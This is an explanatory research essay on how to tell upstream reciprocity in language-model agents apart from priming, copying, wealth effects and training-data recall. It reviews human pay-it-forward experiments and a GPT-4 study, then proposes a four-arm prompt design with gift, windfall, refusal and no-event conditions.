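# Upstream reciprocity in language-model agents: telling it from mood-like priming and copying

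## What upstream reciprocity is and what can be mistaken for it

Upstream reciprocity occurs when being helped by one party makes someone more likely to help a third. Suppose A gives B a chip. Later B meets C, whom B has never dealt with, and can give C a chip or keep it. B shows upstream reciprocity if A's gift makes B more likely to give. Biologists also call this generalized reciprocity, and most people know it as paying it forward. Chiang and Takahashi (2011), in *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, give the example of people who hold a door for those behind them because someone in front held it for them. People often pass kindness on to strangers, as Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) note in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*.

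The same three parties can show two other patterns. In direct reciprocity, B gives a chip back to A. In downstream reciprocity, C gives a chip to A because C has learned that A gave one to B. "Indirect reciprocity" covers both the upstream and downstream kinds, though many authors use it for the downstream kind alone. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, call upstream reciprocity experience-based and downstream reciprocity reputation-based. The upstream giver needs to know only what happened to itself, while the downstream giver needs to know the recipient's record.

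Upstream reciprocity is also the harder one to explain by self-interest. In the simplest version of Dubey and Chakraborty's model, a share x of the population are upstream reciprocators and the rest are defectors, who never help. At any time, a fraction h of the reciprocators are in a helping state. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b. Everyone, including defectors, gains an average of xhb from the helpers they meet. But reciprocators also lose an average of hc by helping, so they do worse than defectors by hc whatever the value of x, and defectors take over.

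Reputation changes that calculation, because an onlooker may later reward B. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse an endless donation game in which no pair meets twice. If only the donor and the recipient see a donation, the only equilibrium for self-interested players is never to give. If everyone sees it, giving can survive as long as players care enough about later rounds. So if a tester lets future partners see B's gift to C, B has a downstream motive and may be giving in order to be rewarded later.

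Most work on indirect reciprocity among language-model agents concerns the downstream kind. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play the Donor Game. The donor sees what the recipient recently gave to others, then gives up some of a resource, and the recipient gets twice that amount. A footnote classes this as downstream. Zhu and colleagues replaced the central record with gossip among the agents. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to call a donor good or bad after the donor helped or refused to help. Vallinder and Hughes cite one exception, a 2024 study by Leng and Yuan that reported both upstream and downstream reciprocity in GPT-4.

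### Where an agent's past comes from

When B is a person, B remembers A's gift. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and an agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model writes. The model usually keeps nothing from one decision to the next, so A's gift can affect B's choice only if the experimenter's software puts a record of it into the context, which is all the text the model receives when it makes a decision. Some systems add a separate memory store, but passages from it must also enter the context before they can affect a choice.

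*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints a prompt template for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The template has a blank labelled as the place for history or memory. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the software fills a similar blank with only the ten most recent rounds of a thirty-round game, so by round twelve the prompt no longer includes a kind act from round one.

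A's help reaches B as text, so an experimenter can delete A's gift, reword it, credit it to someone else, or insert a gift that never took place. Nobody can edit a person's past this way. But the text has particular words, a number, a tone and a layout, and any of these can affect what B writes next, which makes reciprocity hard to tell from priming or copying.

A prompt may also give little detail about the new partner. The donation prompt that Vallinder and Hughes print identifies the partner by a label, "1_3", and then lists that partner's holdings and a short chain of past donations. It doesn't include what anyone gave to the donor. Help the donor had received could affect its decision only through the figure for its own holdings, so the design could hardly have detected upstream reciprocity even if the agents were prone to it.

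Sometimes the text does not mark a change of partner at all. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a naming game in which agents from a population meet in random pairs and earn points for choosing the same word. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) reproduces the prompt, which describes Player 1 playing 100 rounds with Player 2. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli gave several models the same description and asked each five times whether the opponent was one player or a whole population. Every answer was that the game had two players. This did not harm a study of how conventions spread from local choices, but it would invalidate a test of upstream reciprocity, because the text would present C as A, and B's gift to C would be direct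 reciprocity.

### What B may be responding to

From here on, B, the focal agent, is a language-model agent. It receives a chip from A in the first encounter and gives one to C, the new recipient, in the second. At least eight things could explain B's gift to C.

The first is reciprocity proper, in which B responds to having received a benefit from someone. *What is gratitude research missing?* reviews experiments in which people's gratitude depended on whether the benefactor meant to help, how much the benefactor gave up, and how much the help was worth to the recipient. If something similar holds for a model, a deliberate gift that required a sacrifice should influence B's choice more than an accidental one. This claim is about which facts in the record change B's choice, and it doesn't assume that B feels grateful.

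Mood-like priming is a general shift in behaviour caused by the pleasant or unpleasant tone of earlier text. The term does not imply that the model has feelings. Gifts tend to come with friendly words, and a model that has just processed friendly words may produce more generous text of every kind, towards C or anyone else. The literature on people sometimes fails to separate this from reciprocity. For example, *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) describes upstream reciprocity as working through emotional contagion, with gratitude or indebtedness as the link. Tests of language models should separate the two, because the tone of the text can vary independently of the benefit.

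In cross-partner imitation, B does to C what it saw A do, whether or not B gained from it. B would be just as ready to give if it had watched A give the chip to a bystander.

In carry-over copying, B repeats text from its context. The context contains "give 1 chip", and B writes "give 1 chip" again. B is responding to the string itself, so the same string in a worked example or a set of instructions might have the same effect. Matching output is weak evidence even of copying, because two copies of one model may each give one chip simply because that model tends to give one chip. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) measured how much partners' turns overlapped in a game where one player describes an object and the other has to pick it out. Agents' overlap was 0.95 to 1.0 both with real partners and in artificial pairings of players who had not played together. Human overlap grew from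 about 0.10 to about 0.30 with real partners and usually stayed near zero in artificial pairings.

B may also be repeating its own earlier move, whatever the partner did, which is called own-move persistence. In the bare chip example B only receives, so it has no earlier move to repeat. But in many designs the first encounter is a two-sided game, where A and B cooperate or defect at the same time. Even a thank-you message from B is a friendly move that stays in the context.

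A wealth effect can be mistaken for upstream reciprocity and is easy to overlook. After A's gift, B has one more chip, and an agent with more chips may give more away. In that case, B is responding to its own balance, and a chip won in a lottery would have the same effect.

B may also take A's gift as evidence of what people here normally do, and follow the custom. This resembles imitation, but B is acting on a belief about the population. If the text described A as an eccentric in a community of misers, B could no longer infer a custom of giving from the gift, but could still imitate A.

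Finally, B may be recalling published experiments. Papers on paying it forward are very likely in a large model's training text, and an agent that recognises the set-up can reproduce their results. Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection to the naming-game study. They showed the game's description to fourteen models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and the best move, but they were worse at predicting how a population would converge.

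Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that recognising a game does not show that a model acts on the recognition. They add that they chose a game with interchangeable options, so that prior knowledge could not single out a winner. Both points are fair, but the second does not apply to a test of upstream reciprocity, because the published finding that people who have been helped help more favours one option. They concede the problem for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of money and the other accepts or rejects it. In informal trials in early 2024, most models' explanations cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Such explanations are unreliable evidence either way, but a pay-it-forward test looks more like the ultimatum game than the naming game in this respect.

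### Why helped agents helping more settles little

The obvious analysis is to let A help B in some runs and refuse in others, and then compare how often B gives to C:

gap = P(B gives to C | A helped B) − P(B gives to C | A refused B)

A positive gap shows that B's second choice depends on something that differed between the two sets of runs, but nearly everything differed. In the helped runs, the context contains a benefactor, a friendlier exchange, an example of giving, the word "give" followed by a number, a larger balance for B, evidence of a generous community and the outline of a well-known experiment. If B also acted in the first encounter, its move probably differed too, since agents tend to answer cooperation with cooperation. All eight explanations predict a positive gap.

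The difference between giving after help and giving after a refusal can also come from the refusal. People pass on bad treatment as well as good, as the title of *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* states. An agent that gives at its ordinary rate after help and stops giving after a refusal produces the same positive difference as one that becomes more generous after help.

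Even a large difference in cooperation rates doesn't establish reciprocity. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a measure of the same form for repeated games, a "reciprocity index" equal to the rate of cooperation after a partner cooperates minus the rate after a partner defects. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, an index of 88.3 points, and the paper classes it as a strict reciprocator. This clearly shows that the model's moves depend on the course of the game. But in a long run of mutual cooperation, an agent that repays its partner, one that copies its partner's last move and one that repeats its own last move will all cooperate in the next round.

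Higher contributions in a group can look like generosity passing between agents even when they have another cause. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) seated sixteen agents at four tables of four for five periods, changing the groups so that no two agents met twice. At each table the agents chose how many credits to pay into a shared project, and between periods they saw what their last table had paid in. In some runs the researchers added one sentence to every agent's profile, for instance a disposition to do what the people around it were doing. That sentence raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits from a baseline of 5.93. The increase was already there in the first period, at 7.3 credits against 5.7, before any agent had seen anyone else contribute, so the agents were responding to the sentence. Liu and colleagues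 acknowledge that some spreading may have happened later. It can't be detected from the totals, and they say that a separate intervention on what agents see would be needed.

A tester can distinguish these explanations by changing one feature at a time. If the record describes A's gift without the words or number that B will need for its own move, carry-over copying is impossible, but reciprocity should remain. If the chip comes from a lottery, B is as rich as it would be after a gift but has no benefactor. If the software deletes the first encounter from the context but leaves B its extra chip, a gap that persists suggests that wealth is the cause. Published designs already vary some of these features for other reasons. For example, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) holds a repeated prisoner's dilemma fixed and changes the persona,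 the wording of the instructions and the format of the memory.

The cause also matters outside the laboratory. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) placed agents in a shared computing queue where one could give up its slots so that another could work. They caution that such sharing may look like concern for the recipient and still be a means to some larger goal. The same caution applies to an agent that gives up slots after another agent has helped it. If the cause is reciprocity proper, a stranger gains slots only after somebody has helped the agent or forged a record of help, whereas if the cause is mood-like priming, a pleasant message may be enough.

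## What experiments with people have found

Most experimenters who have tested upstream reciprocity in people report that those who receive help then help others more, though a few find no effect. Those who find an effect disagree about whether the benefactor has to mean well, whether people pass on unkindness in the same way, and how long the effects last. Much of the disagreement results from the choice of comparison group, as one recent experiment illustrates.

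### Three games with the same chips

Chuan and Zhang (2025), in *Pay it forward*, aimed to rule out wealth as a rival explanation. Their games have three players, corresponding to A, B and C above. Each chip is worth $1 and becomes two chips when one player passes it to the next.

In the control game, A starts with two chips and makes no decision, B starts with three, and C starts with none. B can keep all three or pass one, which gives C two. In the other two games, A starts with three chips and B with one. If A passes a chip, A has two and B has three, as in the control game. Everyone's holdings and B's options are then the same in all three games, which differ only in where B's chips came from.

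The two treatment games differ in what happens after A refuses. In the exclusive game, B can give to C only if A has given to B. In the nonexclusive game, B can give either way, but has only one chip to give if A refused.

| What has happened to B | Chips before B decides (A, B, C) | Chips if B gives | Share of B players giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift from A, nonexclusive game | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 54.1% |
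| Gift from A, exclusive game | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 53.1% |
| Same chips from the rules, control game | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 44.7% |
| Refusal by A, nonexclusive game | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 2 | 23.3% |

The difference between helped players (54.1%) and refused players (23.3%) is 30.8 percentage points, but A's behavior may not explain all of it, because refused players are also poorer. They hold one chip instead of three, giving it away would leave them with nothing, and A is already ahead of them. Someone who didn't mind A's refusal at all might still keep the chip.

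Players who got their three chips from A gave more often than players in the control game, who got the same three chips from the rules. The difference was 8.4 to 9.4 percentage points, less than a third of the gap between players A helped and players A refused. The remaining 21.4 points, between the control game and the refusal, combine B's response to A with the effect of B having fewer chips. Separating the two would take a fourth game, in which the rules gave A three chips and B one, but Chuan and Zhang didn't run it.

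How far to trust the 8.4 to 9.4 points depends partly on the procedure. The subjects were 403 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Chuan and Zhang used the strategy method, in which each subject states a choice for every role and every situation and learns only afterwards which one will determine the payment. This lets the experimenter compare the same person's choices across situations. However, subjects chose what to do after receiving a gift without having just received one.

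Everyone played the control game first, so the measured effect includes any change in generosity over the session. The true effect is larger than 9 points if people give less as they go on, and smaller if they give more. Only 140 of the 403 participants answered every question about the rules correctly at the first attempt, but the results held when Chuan and Zhang repeated the analysis on those 140 alone.

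The control game does not rule out imitation. In the treatment games, B sees A hand over a chip before choosing whether to hand one over, but in the control game A does nothing. Some of the 9 points could therefore come from B copying A. Tsvetkova and Macy (2014) studied this possibility by separating people who received help from people who watched it.

### The motives in their model

Chuan and Zhang explain the choices with three motives. Altruism means B values other people's chips at some fraction of B's own. Inequity aversion means B dislikes having more than the others, and dislikes having less than them at least as strongly. Indirect reciprocity means B wants to be kind to C if A was kind to B, and unkind to C if A was unkind to B.

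After a gift in the exclusive game, B is willing to give when

2v + 2β + z(2 − q) ≥ 1

The 1 on the right is the chip B gives up. On the left, v is the value B puts on another person's chip, and C receives two. B's dislike of being ahead is β, which favours giving because a gift leaves everyone with two chips. The strength of indirect reciprocity is z, and q is B's estimate of the probability A gave to B passing a chip on. A higher q lowers the left-hand side because the model measures A's kindness by how much A expected B to end up with, which is less if A expected B to give a chip away.

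In the control game the term with z drops out, because nobody has been kind to B. If B has v = 0.3, β = 0.1 and z = 0.3, the left side is 0.8 in this game, so B keeps the chip. After a gift, the left side is at least 1.1, even if A was certain that B would pass a chip on, so B gives. After a refusal, the reciprocity term is negative and giving would put B further behind, so B keeps the chip.

Chuan and Zhang then counted how many subjects behaved as each version of the model predicts. The version with all three motives fits 89% of them. Removing inequity aversion lowers the share to 88%, removing indirect reciprocity lowers it to 70%, and removing altruism lowers it to 31%. A model of pure selfishness fits the roughly 35% of subjects who always keep.

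These shares somewhat overstate the evidence for indirect reciprocity. A model with reciprocity predicts that people are at least as willing to give after a gift as in the control game, so only subjects who give in the control game and keep after a gift contradict it. A model without reciprocity predicts the same choice in both, so a change in either direction contradicts it. About 70% of subjects made the same choice. Roughly 19% kept in the control game and gave after a gift, and the remaining 11% or so did the reverse, which no version of the model explains. If that 11% were careless or close to indifferent, a similar number of the 19% probably were too, and the net difference of 8 or 9 points is a better measure of reciprocity than the 19% that the reciprocity term appears to explain.

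A also had a reason to be generous in these games, since B might pass a gift on to C, but this did not visibly increase giving. Subjects in A's position gave 40.2% of the time in the exclusive game and 39.0% in the nonexclusive game, less than the 44.7% for B in the control game. Chuan and Zhang attribute this to inequity aversion, because if A gives and B keeps everything, A may end up with less than B. Their results suggest that people are more willing to continue a chain of giving than to start one.

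### A test that found nothing

In *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?*, Capraro and Marcelletti (2014) also held B's money constant and found no effect in any of four comparisons. Each of their 572 Mechanical Turk subjects had $0.20 to play with. Some got the money from the experimenters, others from a stranger who had split $0.40 with them, and others from a stranger who had chosen to let them have $0.20 at no personal cost.

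One group of subjects then played a prisoner's dilemma with someone new. They cooperated 33.3% of the time when their money had come from the experimenters, 33.3% after a split and 25.0% after the costless favour. The rest chose whether to keep the $0.20 or share it equally, and 43%, 42% and 48% shared it in those three conditions, respectively.

Most of these null results are weak evidence against Chuan and Zhang's finding, because each group had only 75 to 115 people. For sharing after a split, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 points below the baseline to 12 points above it, which includes a 9-point rise. The intervals for two of the other three comparisons also include one. Only the fall in cooperation after the costless favour is hard to reconcile with a rise of that size.

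Capraro and Marcelletti also asked people to explain their choices. After exclusions, 102 people had received a split and then decided whether to share, and 15 of them wrote that they were passing on what the other person had done for them. The group as a whole shared no more than the baseline group, so these 15 may well have shared anyway.

Capraro and Marcelletti suggest a reason other experimenters found larger effects. When people meet face to face, a favour comes with eye contact, smiles and small talk, which may improve the recipient's mood whether or not the favour itself matters. In other designs, the people who received help had more money to give away.

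### Whether the help has to be deliberate

Suppose that B gets the same benefit from a machine. If B still treats C better, then B's response doesn't depend on anyone's kindness.

Sun, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Intention Promotes Generalized Reciprocity*, used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the division. Students in Ningbo, China, met two experimenters posing as players. In the first round, each student received either 70 or 30 of the 100 tokens split with one of them. Half of the students believed that that player had chosen the split, while the rest believed that a computer program had picked it at random. In the second round, each student divided 100 new tokens with the other player. Sun and colleagues analysed the choices of 116 students.

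Students gave away an average of 52.5 tokens after a person made a generous split and 39.8 after a person made a greedy one. When the computer program chose the split, they gave 47.3 and 45.4, a difference well within chance. The computer condition works as a windfall arm, a control in which B gets the same benefit by chance or by rule instead of from someone. Students in this condition received the same 70 or 30 tokens as the others, so a wealth effect can't explain the 12.7-token difference after a person's choice.

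A second experiment, with different students, replaced tokens with ten interesting jobs (making associations between words) and ten dull ones (counting vowels). Students who had received seven interesting jobs from a person gave the next player an average of 5.0 interesting jobs in the second round, compared with 4.0 for those who had received three. When the jobs had been allocated at random, the averages were 4.3 and 4.4 respectively.

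By contrast, Avalos-Trujillo (2025), in *Upstream reciprocity in the battle of good vs evil*, found that subjects paid help forward even when a computer had helped them. He calls the effect self-referential, meaning that people respond to what has happened to them, largely regardless of whether anyone intended it.

An older experiment by Herne and colleagues (2013) also compared a human with a computer and found no difference. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the strategy method, in which subjects state a response to every possible division. This may have drawn subjects' attention to the amounts and away from who had chosen them. That is plausible, but the strategy method doesn't always eliminate the benefactor's effect, since Chuan and Zhang used it and still found that people gave more when their chips came from a person than when they came from the rules.

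The two sides may also be measuring different things. Every student in Sun's experiments received something in the first round, and no group skipped that round. If receiving tokens makes people more generous regardless of who or what sends them, all four of Sun's groups would have become more generous, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. That effect could explain Avalos-Trujillo's result.

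Suppose an agent gives to C in 50% of runs with no first encounter, 60% after a lottery win (the windfall arm) and 60% after a gift. The extra 10 points are not evidence of upstream reciprocity as section one defined it, because they also appear in the lottery runs, where nobody helped the agent. Avalos-Trujillo's account would still describe a person who behaved this way as paying it forward. Only an increase from the windfall arm to the gift arm would show that the agent responds to a benefactor. In people, that increase was about 9 points in Chuan and Zhang's study and about 5 tokens in 100 in Sun and colleagues' study.

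### Whether people pass on unkindness

Gray, Ward and Norton argued in 2014 that people pass on greed more readily than generosity. *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity*, by Umetani, Yamamoto and colleagues, describes a dictator game that Gray, Ward and Norton ran. People received $6, $3 or nothing from a stranger's $6 and then divided $6 with somebody new. Those who had received nothing divided the money greedily. Those who had received the full $6 divided it equally, which was no more generous than what people who had received $3 did.

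Gray, Ward and Norton attributed the asymmetry to negative affect, or how bad people felt after being treated greedily. Improving people's mood before the second division weakened their tendency to pass greed on. In people, mood may therefore be part of how upstream reciprocity works rather than a rival explanation of it. The gratitude experiments, discussed in a later section, suggest the same for kindness.

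Money is also a confound in this design. People who received nothing were $6 worse off than people who received everything, so they may have made greedy divisions to catch up.

Umetani and colleagues studied taking instead of giving. They analysed responses from 437 people recruited online in Japan. Players A, B and C each began with 100 yen. A took all, half or none of B's money, and B could then take any amount from C. Every participant was in fact B. People took about as much from C as A had taken from them, and they took least when A had taken nothing. Whether A or something like a roulette wheel had set the amount A took made no detectable difference to the overall result.

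Umetani and colleagues call this negative upstream reciprocity, but a desire to recover the loss would explain it just as well. A player who has lost 100 yen can recover it by taking 100 yen from a stranger, whether a person or a roulette wheel caused the loss. Umetani and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing earlier work in which people tried to recover losses at a third party's expense. Intention mattered in only one case. Among people who had lost everything, those who believed more strongly that justice wins in the end took more from C, but only if A had taken the money on purpose.

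In contrast, Avalos-Trujillo found that people pass on kindness but not unkindness. He suggests that gratitude buffers the effects of being helped or harmed.

Sun and colleagues offer the fairest comparison of generosity and greed, because their computer condition holds earnings constant. Compared with the same split from the program, a generous split chosen by a person raised giving by 5.2 tokens and a greedy one lowered it by 5.5, so the two effects were about equal in size. With jobs instead of tokens, generous treatment again made a clear difference, while the drop after greedy treatment was small enough to be chance. These results don't support the claim that greed has a much stronger effect than generosity. The large negative effects appear in designs where the people treated badly are also the poorest, as in the refusal branch of Chuan and Zhang's nonexclusive game.

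Unkindness may also depend on who C is. *Humans reciprocate intentional harm by discriminating against group peers* (Hugh-Jones, Ron and Zultan, 2017) reports an experiment in which people played a trust game and then allocated money between others. People took revenge on members of the offender's group when the harm was intentional. A tester who gives A and C similar names, or describes both as members of one team, may therefore measure retaliation against a group rather than how the agent treats an unconnected stranger.

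### How long the effect lasts

In most of these experiments, each person makes one decision after receiving help. Horita and colleagues studied repeated decisions. They put 131 students at Hokkaido University into groups of 17 or 19 and had each student make up to 45 decisions. Each time, the student received 10 yen and could keep it or donate it to the next person in the chain, who would receive double the amount. Before choosing, the student learned whether the previous person had donated to them. Players got a new three-letter name after every decision, so nobody could build a reputation or repay a particular partner.

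In their first two decisions, students donated more after receiving a donation than after being refused one, but from the third decision onwards the difference was no longer significant. Over the whole game, they donated 42% of the time in both cases. Character did predict giving, as students whom a questionnaire had classed as prosocial a month or two earlier had about seven and a half times the odds of donating that the others had.

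The same students also played a version with reputations, in which they learned how the recipient had treated someone else. They gave 71% of the time to people who had donated and 47% of the time to people who had not, and this difference persisted through the session. Even the students classed as selfish tended to cooperate, since they benefited from looking generous.

Horita and colleagues then checked whether gifts came in longer runs than chance would produce, as they should if each gift makes the next more likely. In the pay-it-forward game, the run lengths matched what one would expect if everyone decided independently and gave 42% of the time. At that rate, about one run in thirty reaches five gifts even when givers don't influence each other.

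The well-known stories of customers paying for the next person's order need the same check. Horita and colleagues mention a chain of 228 customers at a coffee shop in Winnipeg, and Chuan and Zhang mention one of 900 cars at a Dairy Queen in Minnesota. Long chains will form wherever nearly everyone is willing to pay, whatever the reason. To show that receiving a free coffee matters, researchers would have to know how often customers pay for a stranger when nobody has paid for them.

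The reason the effect fades is less certain. Horita and colleagues suggest that upstream reciprocity depends on gratitude and other positive emotions, which are short-lived. They also note that it lasted longer in experiments where three or four people formed a fixed circle. There, a gift may come back to the giver within a few steps, so continuing to give can be in the giver's own interest.

Theory gives a related reason not to expect a robust habit. Nowak and Roch (2007) showed that upstream reciprocity does not evolve on its own but can evolve alongside direct reciprocity or in a spatial structure where neighbours keep meeting. The basic difficulty, as the calculation in the previous section shows, is that helpers give up something that defectors keep. More recently, *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* added reputation as another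 mechanism that upstream reciprocity could combine with. These results concern which strategies survive competition over many generations. They make a weak and easily disturbed tendency in people less surprising, but they don't predict what a particular person will do after a stranger's favour, let alone what a language model will do after reading about one.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) sent 189 requests to members of an online community that provides a free service to travellers. The requests came from profiles of fictitious travellers, half of whom had a history of providing the service to others. Members accepted 28.1% of requests from travellers with such a history and 12.9% of the rest, which is good evidence of downstream reciprocity.

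To test for upstream reciprocity, van Apeldoorn and Schram used the number of references that earlier hosts had left on each member's page as a proxy for how much help that member had received. Members with more of these references were no more likely to agree, and if anything slightly less likely. But help was not randomly assigned, and they point out that people with many such references may be those who use the community mainly to receive. The references also cover a member's whole past, so they could not reveal an effect that fades after two decisions. The study therefore provides evidence against a strong and lasting effect, but little evidence about a brief one.

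### What a tester should expect

If an agent behaved like the people in these experiments, a gift would raise its giving by between zero and about 10 percentage points over a control with equal holdings. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, distinguishing the 54.1% giving rate after help from the control's 44.7% takes roughly 440 independent decisions in each arm. Distinguishing it from the 23.3% rate after a refusal takes about 35. A small test can therefore show a clear difference between helped and refused agents while having little chance of detecting the part due to the gift.

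The better-controlled human experiments have not found effects much larger than 10 points against a matched control. A larger effect in a model could be genuine, since models may not be as weakly reciprocal as people are. But copying a move from the context can easily produce large effects, so a tester who sees an agent go from 40% to 95% should check for copying before concluding that the agent is unusually reciprocal.

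Help from a person should increase giving. The effect of bad treatment is harder to predict, and most reports of a strong effect come from designs that also left the victim poorer. Testing help and refusal separately, each with its own control for how much the participant has, is safer than combining them in a single difference.

The effect should be clearest in the first decision after the gift. Averaging over forty decisions would have hidden it in Horita's students, and could hide it in an agent too. But there is no strong reason to expect the effect to fade in a model as it did in the students. A person's gratitude wears off, while the record of a gift stays word for word in a model's context until the software removes it. If an agent, unlike Horita's students, still gives more at its fortieth decision, this unchanged text is one possible cause.

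## Setting up the two encounters and their baselines

### The test on GPT-4

Only one published study appears to have tested a language model directly for upstream reciprocity. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) ran classic economics experiments on GPT-4, and their February 2024 revision includes a pay-it-forward game. Vallinder and Hughes cite the game's result as upstream reciprocity, but a simple rule that ignores where the money came from would produce the same pattern.

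Leng and Yuan took the game from *Direct vs indirect reciprocity* (2001), an experiment by Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues. The agent receives a sum from another player and then decides how much of it to give away. In one version the money goes back to the player who gave it, which is direct reciprocity, and in the other it goes to a stranger. Leng and Yuan chose the sums at random. GPT-4 passed on about half of what it received, and it gave strangers about as much as it gave its benefactors.

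Larger gifts therefore led to larger gifts onward. Since the sums were random, the size of the sum must have caused the increase. But an agent that splits whatever it holds would behave the same way. If x is the sum received and g the amount passed on, the rule is

g = x / 2

An agent with this rule passes on 20 after receiving 40, and 40 after receiving 80. It would do so if the money came from a person, a lottery or a payroll error. To find out whether the giver matters, a tester has to compare the two cases at the same x:

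effect of the giver = g(x from a person) − g(x from no one)

Leng and Yuan measured only the first term, because they had no arm (a set of runs with the same set-up) in which the money arrived without a giver. If GPT-4 was splitting what it held, the second term is also x/2 and the effect of the giver is zero.

The equal treatment of benefactors and strangers fits the splitting rule well, because that rule depends on the agent's own holdings and not on who the recipient is. An agent that repays kindness would probably favour the player who had been kind to it. The equal treatment is therefore evidence against reciprocity, but it doesn't refute it, because an agent could be equally inclined to repay a benefactor and to give to a stranger.

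Leng and Yuan also used GPT-4 to sort the agents' written reasons, and concluded that fairness was the main motive, whereas the literature on people stresses emotions such as gratitude. The emphasis on fairness also fits splitting, since "fair" is the natural word for dividing a lottery win in half. However, stated reasons would not establish the cause even if most of them had mentioned gratitude, because the prompt describes a gift, and text about gifts often mentions gratitude, whatever determines the amount.

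The best case for taking the stated reasons seriously is in Leng and Yuan's later rewrite of the paper, which covers eight models. They labelled each sentence of a model's written reasoning by the value it expressed, such as fairness or self-interest, and compared runs that had the same prompt. Runs that mentioned altruism or fairness were more likely to end in a generous choice, and those that mentioned self-interest were less likely to. Leng and Yuan consider the relationship causal because the reasoning varies only by chance when the prompt is fixed. This is decent evidence that the written reasons are connected to the choice. But a test of upstream reciprocity has to identify which fact in the prompt leads to the choice, and comparing runs with identical prompts can't show that.

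The February 2024 paper also includes two-player games in which GPT-4 chose how to treat a partner who had just shown it good or ill will. A partner's goodwill did not make GPT-4 more generous, and Leng and Yuan conclude that the agents "do not seem to demonstrate positive reciprocity". It would be strange for an agent not to return a partner's kindness but to pass it on to a stranger. Taken together, the two results most likely mean that GPT-4 tends to divide money evenly and that the benefactor has little effect on the division.

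### Later tests on other models

Leng and Yuan's eight-model version also reports "indirect reciprocity", but of the downstream kind. The model, as Person C, reads that Person A helped or harmed Person B, then chooses payoffs for itself and A. C is therefore responding to A's record. The paper at one point calls this generalized reciprocity, so a reader searching for that term could easily mistake it for a pay-it-forward test. None of the prompts in the appendix lets an agent that has received help give to a third party.

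The design is still worth studying because its problems would carry over to an upstream test. Leng and Yuan ran each model 1,200 times, with five repetitions for each combination of 120 sets of payoffs and two possible choices by A. They measured reciprocity as the rate of helpful choices after A had helped minus the rate after A had misbehaved. Seven of the eight models had a positive score, and the two GPT models had the highest. But a model can get a positive score just by withholding help after A misbehaves, even if A's help doesn't make it more helpful. This may be why GPT-4 scored so well here after showing no positive reciprocity in the earlier games, although OpenAI had also updated the model in between.

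Copying could produce the same scores. In these prompts, the second player's options mirror the first player's. If option A1 gives A 200 points and B 600, then option B1 gives B 200 and A 600, so the option with the same number as A's choice always gives A what A gave B. The prompt also includes the label of A's choice, so a model that answered "1" after reading "A1" and "2" after reading "A2" would get a perfect score for reciprocity.

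GPT-3.5, the smaller LLaMA 3 model and Mixtral responded about as strongly to help that A gave someone else as to help they had received themselves. Leng and Yuan suggest that training leads models not to put personal dealings first the way people do. That may be right, but a model that copies the option number would also respond equally strongly in both games. Swapping the labels at random, as a later section describes, would distinguish the two explanations.

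In the direct game, a helpful choice by A also leaves the model with more points. Leng and Yuan tested wealth separately by telling three models that their household income was $17,000, $74,202 or $216,056, and by varying the value of 100 points from $0.01 to $10,000. Neither made much difference to how the models divided points, though GPT-4 and Mixtral were slightly more self-interested at the lowest income. A tester should still account for holdings, because household income is background information, whereas in the gift game GPT-4's giving closely followed the amount it had in hand.

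There appears to be no direct test of upstream reciprocity on any model newer than GPT-4. *SODE* (2026) evaluates language-model agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but it defines indirect reciprocity as using reputation to decide how to treat strangers, which again is the downstream kind. The GPT-4 result may also not apply to current models. *SUVA*, the journal version of the eight-model study, reports that further training after a model's initial training can systematically change its social preferences.

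### A prompt with four versions of the past

The missing control is easy to add. In the example below, the agents' prompts differ only in a passage about what happened earlier in the week, which goes where the brackets are.

> You manage a small water plant that reopens next week. Each filter cartridge you hold will then run the plant for one day. [What happened this week.] You now have 13 cartridges. The Corrie plant, whose manager you have never dealt with, can run for 9 days. You may ship 3 of your cartridges there, where they would last 5 days. Corrie's manager has no decision to make and would not learn where the cartridges came from. Nobody else will know what you chose, and you will not deal with Corrie or Halden again. Answer SHIP or STORE.

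In the gift arm, the passage in brackets is:

> On Monday you had 7 cartridges. On Tuesday the manager of the Halden plant decided to let you have 6 of hers.

In the windfall arm:

> On Monday you had 7 cartridges. The manager of the Halden plant was away. On Tuesday 6 more turned up in an unmarked crate.

In the refusal arm:

> On Monday you had 7 cartridges. On Tuesday the manager of the Halden plant decided not to give you any of hers. Later that day 6 more turned up in an unmarked crate.

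In the no-event arm:

> On Monday you had 13 cartridges. The manager of the Halden plant was away. On Tuesday you still had 13.

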